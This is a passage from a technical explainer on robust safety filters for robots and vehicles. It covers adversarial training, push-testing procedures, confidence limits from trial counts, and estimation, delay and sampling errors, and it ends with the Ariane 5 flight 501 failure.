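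These trials show clearly that the gameplay filter is better than no filter. The evidence that it is better than the critic filter on the S40 is much weaker. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a difference at least as large as seven against four if the two filters are equally good. The Go2 results don't show whether the gameplay filter or the manufacturer's controller is better, although the gameplay filter faced stronger tugs on average in its successful runs. Nguyen and colleagues warn against detailed comparisons because nobody can pull a rope the same way twice.

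They also tested the S40 on ground that the training had not included, with a 15-degree slope and foam mounds up to 15 cm high. The robot completed all ten runs with the gameplay filter, five of ten with the critic filter, and five of ten without a filter. The gameplay filter made the robot slower, with successful runs averaging 41 seconds, compared with 16 seconds without a filter.

In a separate test, the researchers pulled the S40 from both sides and at two ranges of angle. The strongest pull the fallback policy withstood ranged from 59 to 99 N, depending on the direction, compared with 43 to 72 N for a policy trained with random disturbances instead of an adversary. Random training rarely produces the worst push, because that requires a specific combination of direction, strength and point of contact. The simple controller that holds the low stance withstood at least 140 N from every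 direction tested. Much of the protection may therefore come from reaching that stance in time.

### Making the training converge

Adversarial training can get stuck in a cycle. The adversary learns to push from the left, the fallback policy learns to brace against it, and the adversary switches to the right. If the policy then forgets how to handle pushes from the left, the adversary switches back and the cycle repeats.

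*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes two changes to reduce this problem. The adversary learns faster than the fallback policy, so the policy always trains against a strong response to its current behaviour. The critic's updates also account for how both players will change in response.

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the policy, and some technical conditions hold. At this equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's network makes it more effective, and no small change to the policy's network helps once the adversary has responded. A very different adversary might still do better, so convergence doesn't prove that the robot can survive every push up to the training limit.

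The paper compares two policies for the Go2, one trained with MAGICS and the other with ISAACS, both against forces of at most 50 N. A person tugged the real robot from different angles. The MAGICS policy kept the robot up for the whole 25-second test, with a peak force above 120 N, while the ISAACS policy failed under a peak force below 120 N. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, and the two policies faced different tugs, so this result is a demonstration rather than a measurement of reliability.

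Their simulations provide better evidence that a stronger adversary matters. In one set of games, a controller tried to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright while an adversary interfered. A controller from ordinary adversarial training won 80% of games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 61% against the MAGICS adversary. Testing a controller only against the adversary it trained with can therefore make it look safer than it is.

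### Switching from yielding to resisting

A robot may do better to yield to a gentle pull and resist only when it is about to fall. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a compliant policy for yielding and a separate policy for resisting falls. The compliant policy adds kF to the robot's commanded velocity, where F is the external force and k sets how readily the robot yields. With k = 0.01 m/s per newton, a 50 N pull changes the target velocity by 0.5 m/s.

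The safe policy tries to move the feet to where they can support the robot again. In each horizontal direction, the centre of the supporting feet must move by

√(z/g)·v + Fz/(mg),

where z is the height of the body, v its speed, m its mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 15 kg robot with its body 25 cm above the ground, moving at 0.5 m/s in the direction of a 100 N push, this distance is 25 cm. The safe policy also turns the robot so that the force acts along its body, because a four-legged robot can withstand more force lengthwise than sideways.

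A learned safety critic decides when to switch:

- Zhang and colleagues simulated the compliant policy under random forces and saved the 150 time steps before each failure.
- They restarted the simulation from these states with the safe policy in control and recorded whether it recovered.
- They trained the critic to predict recovery from the robot's own sensor readings.
- During operation, the safe policy takes over when the critic's output falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.9 in the main simulations.

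In simulations with forces of 300 to 600 N, the robot withstood 91% of disturbances with the learned critic and 68% with a simpler rule that switched when the body rotated faster than one radian per second.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC-Loco with their own versions of two earlier controllers, HAC-Loco and FACET. In simulation, all three withstood at least 93% of forces between 100 and 200 N. Between 500 and 600 N, SAC-Loco withstood 84%, FACET 36% and HAC-Loco 18%. SAC-Loco was trained on forces of up to 700 N in each horizontal direction, so these simulations don't test it beyond its training range.

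Zhang and colleagues then asked a person to make a real Go2 fall by dragging it with a rope, and collected five failures for each of the earlier controllers. The average peak force in these failures was 120 N for HAC-Loco and 194 N for FACET. SAC-Loco had no failures, but its failure rate can't be calculated because they don't report how many times the person pulled it or how hard. HAC-Loco and FACET had both survived about 94% of simulated forces between 100 and 200 N, so either the person found unusually effective pulls or the simulation was too easy.

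### Jumping and landing safely

Some tasks require a robot to leave a stable position. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a Go2 robot that must jump across a 25 cm gap. A filter that only avoids falls may keep the robot from completing the jump, and in simulation the robot's hind legs stayed on the starting side. With a filter that also required it to reach the far side, the robot jumped but failed to land safely.

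Their filter also requires the robot to stay safe on the far side. It uses two learned values. The first identifies landing states from which the robot can stay safely on the far side despite every permitted disturbance. The second identifies states from which the robot can reach one of those landing states without first landing in a state from which it can't stay safe. Training for both values includes an adversary.

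With this filter, the robot built up momentum, crouched, jumped and landed safely in simulation and on hardware. Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the filter would preserve the robot's ability to complete the task from almost every state where this is possible. The proof assumes that disturbances stay within the bound, and it does not cover errors in the learned values.

### Why surviving a stronger tug is not a guarantee

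A robot trained with pushes of up to 50 N that survives a 120 N tug has shown some margin, but it may still fall under a longer 50 N push. Ignoring the forces at the feet, a 120 N tug lasting 0.2 seconds changes a 15 kg robot's speed by 1.6 m/s, while a 50 N push lasting one second changes it by 3.3 m/s.

Direction and timing also matter. A push that a robot can absorb with all four feet on the ground may topple it when the leg it needs for support is in the air. A simulated adversary can measure the robot's joint speeds and choose a new force many times a second, which a person with a rope can't do.

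Nguyen and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained a new adversary against each trained controller, then ran 1,000 simulated games for every pairing, using the same starting states. They also tested the controllers with random disturbances from the permitted range.

| Disturbance | Gameplay filter, games without a fall | Critic filter, games without a fall |
|---|---|---|
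| Random, any permitted disturbance | 84% | 86% |
| Random, extreme values only | 89% | 86% |
| Adversary trained against the critic filter | 45% | 44% |
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

The gameplay filter survived most random disturbances but almost none of those chosen by the adversary trained against it. That adversary was also much more effective against the critic filter than the one trained against the critic filter itself. The critic filter's 44% therefore overstated its worst-case performance, and even 3% may overstate the gameplay filter's if a better adversary exists. The games don't show whether any other policy could have survived the same attacks.

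### Searching for failures that push tests miss

Engineers can use such adversaries to look for weaknesses in a controller that someone else trained. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed such a search for walking robots. The adversary can apply forces to the robot, add errors to its estimate of its tilt, or give it difficult velocity commands. The adversary receives a penalty for every time step before the robot fails, and rewards for tilting or shaking the robot or overloading its motors.

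The researchers limit how large each attack can be and how fast it can change. Without these limits, the adversary tends to jump between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. The researchers found a series of small errors in the sensor readings that made a very robust walking controller fall on flat ground. The same controller had run in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

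A simpler experiment shows how the search works with pushes. A simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. The adversary could change its push at every control step, with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The experiment had three stages:

1. The adversary could push to only one side. It learned to make the robot fall.
2. The researchers retrained the walking controller against this adversary.
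3. They trained a new adversary that could push to either side. It made the robot fall again, mainly by using the side that the first adversary could not.

Retraining against known failures left another weakness. Shi and colleagues also warn that training on too many adversarial examples can make the robot overly cautious.

For comparison, they list four ordinary tests: a constant push, random pushes that change every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions at the same interval, and a single impact. None of these responds to what the robot is doing. Suppose a fall requires three pushes in a row, each in a specific one of eight directions and at a specific one of five moments in the stride. Three random pushes would have a 1 in 64,000 chance of matching that sequence.

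The search can prove that a simulated controller has a weakness, but not that it has none. Shi and colleagues applied forces only in simulation, because they could not control them precisely enough on the real robot.

### A test procedure

A single peak force is a poor summary of a push test. The following procedure gives a more useful record:

1. Apply the push with a machine, such as a winch or a swinging weight, and record the force over time, its direction, the point of contact and the moment in the robot's stride.
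2. Keep the direction and duration fixed, and raise the force until the robot falls. Record this force as the failure threshold. Repeat the series several times and keep every result, because the lowest threshold matters more for safety than the average.
3. Keep the force and direction fixed, and raise the duration until the robot falls.
4. Keep the force and duration fixed, and change the direction in small steps. Repeat the tests with other points of contact and at other moments in the stride.
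5. Search for the worst combinations in simulation, and try them on the real robot with a harness to catch it.
6. Choose the limits to claim for the robot, and run new trials at those limits without changing the controller.

Changing one quantity at a time shows the effect of each but can miss dangerous combinations. Zhang and colleagues simulated all 2,304 combinations of 12 forces, 16 directions and 12 durations, running each 30 times. That took about 69,000 runs, far too many for a real robot. Hardware tests can focus on the combinations that cause trouble in simulation and a sample of the rest.

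### What a run of successes can show

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate still consistent with n successes at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
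| 299 | 1% |

Twenty successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. If the robot fails once in 20 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 22%. Both limits are one-sided. The earlier slippery-ramp test used a stricter two-sided interval, so it required about 370 successes to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

The same formula applies to failure thresholds. If 20 independent series all end in a fall, and the lowest threshold is 60 N, up to 14% of future series could still end in a fall below 60 N.

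Testing a robot under several conditions makes it harder to be confident in all the results at once. Suppose a robot passes 20 trials in each of 24 combinations of direction and duration. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 14% for each combination, but there is a good chance that at least one of the 24 limits is wrong. For 95% confidence that all of them hold, each limit must rise to about 27%.

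The trials must also be independent, and the test pushes must resemble those the robot will meet. Twenty pulls by the same person on the same floor may all miss the same weakness. Even with random pushes, a robot that would fall after 1% of them has an 82% chance of passing all 20 trials. The calculated failure rate applies only to the mix of pushes in the test, so it does not limit how often the robot could fall if an opponent deliberately chose the worst push.

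If engineers retrain the controller after a fall, they have to start the count again, because the earlier successes belong to a different controller.

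## Physical failures outside the disturbance model

A robot that withstands every push in a test can still fail because a sensor gives a wrong reading or its motors respond late. Raising the disturbance bound is a poor remedy for the errors in this section, which need other margins or a different model. In the car's equations, d is an extra acceleration, so a larger bound adds stopping distance in proportion to the square of the speed.

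Suppose the position sensor places the wall 1 m farther away than it is. At 1 m/s, even a disturbance bound of 4 m/s² requires only 0.5 m for stopping, so the car hits the wall before the filter starts to brake. A disturbance observer wouldn't detect the error from the residuals, because a constant offset doesn't affect the measured speed and the car appears to move exactly as the model predicts.

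### Wrong state estimates

Most robots can't measure their whole state. An estimator, such as a Kalman filter, combines noisy measurements with a model's predictions. It produces an estimate of the state and a covariance, which describes how large the error is likely to be. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why a standard HJ filter fails when it receives such an estimate:

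- The true state may already be outside the certified set when the estimate reaches its edge.
- The error keeps changing as measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may be too small a moment later.

For example, suppose the car's estimated speed is 10 m/s but its true speed is 11 m/s, and it starts braking fully 12.5 m from the wall. Without a push, it stops 40 cm short of the wall. With a push of 1 m/s², which is within its certificate's bound, it hits the wall at 4.6 m/s.

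Paudel and Borquez make the estimator part of the game that HJ reachability solves. The state of the game now includes the estimate and its covariance, and the method changes two things:

- The adversary also controls the innovation, which is the difference between each measurement and the value the estimator expected. It may choose any innovation within κ standard deviations, so it can mislead the estimator at the worst moments.
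- The failure set grows by κ standard deviations of the position error, taken in the direction where the error is largest.

If the resulting value V is positive, the true position is outside the failure set with a probability that depends on κ. In two dimensions, this probability is at least 86.5% with κ = 2 and 98.9% with κ = 3. These probabilities apply to each instant separately, and Paudel and Borquez don't prove a limit on the probability of a collision over a whole run.

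The method was tested in three simulations. A vehicle had to avoid a pursuer, a quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle in wind, and a car located itself with a beacon whose signal became noisier with distance. The table shows how many runs with κ = 3 ended in a collision. The ranges for the pursuit cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

| Filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Car with beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
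| None | 25–31% | 100% | 93% |
| HJ filter using the estimate | 24–30% | 71% | 61% |
| HJ filter with a fixed margin for long-run uncertainty | 7–11% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| HJ filter with a fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 4–7% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimation-aware filter | 0.1–2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The standard filter did little to prevent collisions in the pursuit because it intervened too late. The fixed margins helped, but corrections to the estimate gradually used them up. The estimation-aware filter prevented nearly all collisions, though it intervened in 91–100% of the runs. Paudel and Borquez attribute the high intervention rate to the deliberately large sensor noise and to the assumption that every innovation is as harmful as possible.

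A well-chosen fixed margin can do almost as well as the new filter. For the quadrotor, a margin of two standard deviations at the largest uncertainty also prevented every collision and left about the same average clearance as the filter with κ = 3. The filter had a clearer advantage in the beacon test, where the uncertainty varied along the route. There it changed the task controller's commands 36% less than the fixed margin that prevented all collisions.

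The guarantee holds only if the covariance correctly describes the real error. If the sensor has a constant 1 m offset that the estimator doesn't model, the covariance can be small while the error is large. The filter also relies on a neural network's approximation of V. Where a grid calculation was available for comparison, the pursuit network classified about 4–8.5% of the unsafe region as safe.

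### Delay between measurement and action

Suppose the car's brakes respond 0.2 seconds after each command, a delay the model omits. At 10 m/s, the car travels 2 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 10.5 m of the certified 12.5 m. With no disturbance, it needs another 10 m to stop, so it still stops before the wall. If the push is 1 m/s², the car speeds up to 10.2 m/s during the delay and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

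The delay cuts the steady push the car can withstand from 1 m/s² to about 0.2 m/s². Tests on a flat road in calm weather would not reveal this, because the margin for disturbances would cover the delay.

Raising the bound to 2 m/s² prevents the collision at 10 m/s, since the car then starts braking 16.7 m from the wall and needs only 15 m to stop. At 5 m/s, the car starts braking at 4.2 m but needs 4.4 m, so it still hits the wall, at 1.4 m/s. At 20 m/s, it starts braking nearly 12 m earlier than it needs to. The margin is too small at low speeds and too large at high speeds because it grows with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to a delay grows roughly in proportion to the speed.

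A better solution is to apply the certificate to the state the car will be in when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) does this with a predictor. The controller stores the commands that have not yet taken effect, simulates the system under them from the current state, and uses the predicted state to choose the next command. If the prediction is exact, the predicted state behaves like the state of a system without a delay, and the usual CBF guarantee applies.

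At 10 m/s with the brakes off, the predictor starts braking 14.5 m from the wall, because the car will be 12.5 m away when the brakes respond. This is still half a metre too late if the push is 1 m/s², since the prediction ignores the push during the delay. Kiss and colleagues therefore treat the effect of prediction errors as a bounded disturbance and add a margin that is largest near the edge of the safe set.

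A wrong delay estimate also causes prediction errors. If the true delay is 0.3 seconds and the predictor assumes 0.2, the predicted position is wrong by 1 m at 10 m/s and by 3 m at 30 m/s. To bound this error, a designer must limit both the speed and the error in the delay estimate.

In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) use the same division for an automated truck. Their controller predicts ahead by the truck's response delay and treats the remaining model uncertainty as a disturbance. They report benefits in simulation over designs that ignore the delay and designs that treat it as a disturbance.

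### Control applied only at sampling instants

A digital controller calculates a command and holds it for a fixed period before calculating the next. But the CBF proof assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety.

For example, the filter for the robot near the line requires u ≥ −x + 0.2, so at 1 m from the line it permits a speed of 0.8 m/s towards the line. If the controller holds this command for 1.5 seconds, the robot travels 1.2 m and ends up 20 cm past the line, even with no disturbance. Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.34 m/s prevents this, but a robot that starts 3 m away would still end up about 1 m past the line. If the controller updates every 0.1 seconds, the original margin is enough from any distance.

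The research offers several ways to allow for sampling. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* adds a margin for the error that can build up between updates. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead limits how far h may fall from one sampling instant to the next:

h(x_{k+1}) − h(x_k) ≥ −γ(h(x_k)) + δ.

Here γ determines the permitted fall, and δ is a buffer for what happens between the two instants. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state stays in a slightly larger safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough. Sampling faster reduces this error.

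Sampling delay and brake delay add up, and faster sampling reduces only the first. If the car is moving at 10 m/s, its controller updates every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, it may travel up to 3 m beyond the edge of the certified set before it slows. It then hits the wall at 2.2 m/s, even without a push.

A designer can measure these effects separately on hardware. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) changed a simple vehicle's mass in some tests and its control-loop frequency in others to find out when it remained safe.

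### Treating model error as a disturbance

Modelling every error separately takes a lot of work, so some engineers prefer to count them all as disturbances. Knoedler, So and colleagues did this with a Crazyflie quadcopter in *Safety on the Fly* (2025). They modelled it with the car's basic equations, as if each position command directly produced an acceleration. An onboard controller actually turned the commands into motion, and they treated the difference as an acceleration disturbance within a fixed range.

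Their filter constructs a CBF while the quadcopter flies. At each update, it simulates a fixed policy for five seconds under 64 random disturbance sequences and records the worst constraint violation. It then calculates how this value changes with the current state and uses the result as a CBF. The filter ran 100 times a second on a laptop.

The researchers placed an obstacle in the way of six random flight paths. The quadcopter avoided it on all six with the robust filter and hit it on all six with a filter that assumed no disturbance. The second filter also worked when α was small enough, but the right value is hard to know beforehand. The robust filter was safe for every value tested.

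The approach can work well on a real machine with a very simple model. However, six successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, and 64 random sequences may not include the worst one. The simulated horizon can also be too short. For a simulated Segway, the version without disturbances accepted unsafe states with a five-second horizon, while ten seconds was enough. Knoedler and colleagues leave onboard perception to future work, so the flights were not designed to test errors in how the quadcopter senses its surroundings.

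Some delays can also count as disturbances. Brakes that apply each command 0.2 seconds late have the same effect as a push equal to the missing braking. If the command jumps from zero to 5 m/s², this push is 5 m/s² for 0.2 seconds. An effort budget suits this kind of push, which adds only 1 m/s in total. With no other disturbance, a budget of 1 m/s requires allowing (v + 1)²/10 metres for a car at speed v to stop, which is only 10 cm more than the car needs with the delay, whatever its speed.

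An error in the state estimate can be treated as a disturbance if the controller responds to it smoothly. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) proves this for errors in a predicted state. If the command changes by at most c per unit change in the state, a state error of ε changes the command by at most cε. For the robot near the line, c is 1 per second, so a position error of 5 cm acts like a disturbance of at most 0.05 m/s. A filter that switches abruptly from no braking to full braking has no such limit, because a tiny error near the switching point can switch the command from one extreme to the other.

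Engineers can use a similar approach when they have no equations for the machine. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, work with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change them. The disturbance is a change to these predictions. An adversary looks for the most harmful change, subject to two limits:

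- The changed prediction must stay close to the original one.
- It must resemble states in the training data, so that the adversary can't invent impossible events.

Seo and Bajcsy set both limits using recorded runs that the model had not trained on. They take the largest error in each run and choose a limit that, for example, 99% of the runs stay within. A new run then stays within the limit from start to finish with about that probability, if it takes place under the same conditions as the recorded runs.

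In one simulation, a car randomly steered in the opposite direction to its command, a fault for which the world model had no explicit term. The failure rate was 11.4% with an ordinary world-model filter and 3.8% with the proposed filter. On a real Franka robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. Using the same idea to choose among actions proposed by a learned policy raised the robot's success rate from 35% to 70%.

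These are large improvements on tasks where a disturbance bound is hard to specify. But the limit that excludes impossible events also excludes real events missing from the data. More generally, a designer can treat an error as a disturbance if it changes the predicted motion by a bounded amount and the controller has enough control authority to respond. The constant sensor offset does not meet these conditions for a car that brakes abruptly, and neither does an error in the definition of failure.

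### A missing way of failing

A certificate protects only against the failures in its constraint set. Suppose another car follows 8 m behind the braking car, also at 10 m/s. The following driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The following car covers an extra 10 m during that second, so it hits the braking car from behind. The braking car may still stop short of the wall, as its certificate guarantees.

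A larger disturbance bound makes the filter brake earlier but no more gently, so the rear collision still happens. To prevent it, the designer must add the position and speed of the car behind to the state and count the rear collision as a failure. The filter's calculations may then show that no command avoids both collisions, which the original certificate could not have shown.

Some failures are hard to express as a formula using positions and speeds. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot that may flip a fried egg upside down while sliding it onto a plate. They train a classifier on labelled observations to recognise such failures in the world model's numerical representation. A filter can then cover these failures, but the classifier may miss a type of failure that has no labelled examples.

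### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The official investigation, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), found that the rocket failed because a number in its software exceeded a limit that engineers had considered safe for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. The weather was acceptable, the engines worked normally, and the investigation found no relevant external cause.

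While aligning its sensors, a navigation unit on the rocket calculated the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after the launch sequence began, the value was too large to convert, and the unit reported an error and shut down.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal bias, this was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

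Several decisions kept this assumption from being checked:

- The project partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.
- The full flight simulations used a software substitute for the navigation unit instead of the real one.
- The source code gave no reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the decision hard for outside reviewers to find.

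The calculation wasn't needed at the time, because the alignment software produced meaningful results only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had no such requirement, but the engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets could share software.

The rocket carried a second navigation unit as a backup, with identical hardware and software. It measured the same motion, calculated the same excessive value and shut down first. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the resulting aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

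A backup helps when failures are independent. If each of two units fails at random on one flight in 1,000, both fail on only one flight in a million. But a design error that both units share can make them fail together every time. The Inquiry Board traced the decision to shut down a unit after any error to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. The hardware in both units still worked, and the Board argued that they could have kept sending their best estimates.

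The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the equipment's limits. It also concluded that a written statement of the navigation unit's operating limits would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory before launch.
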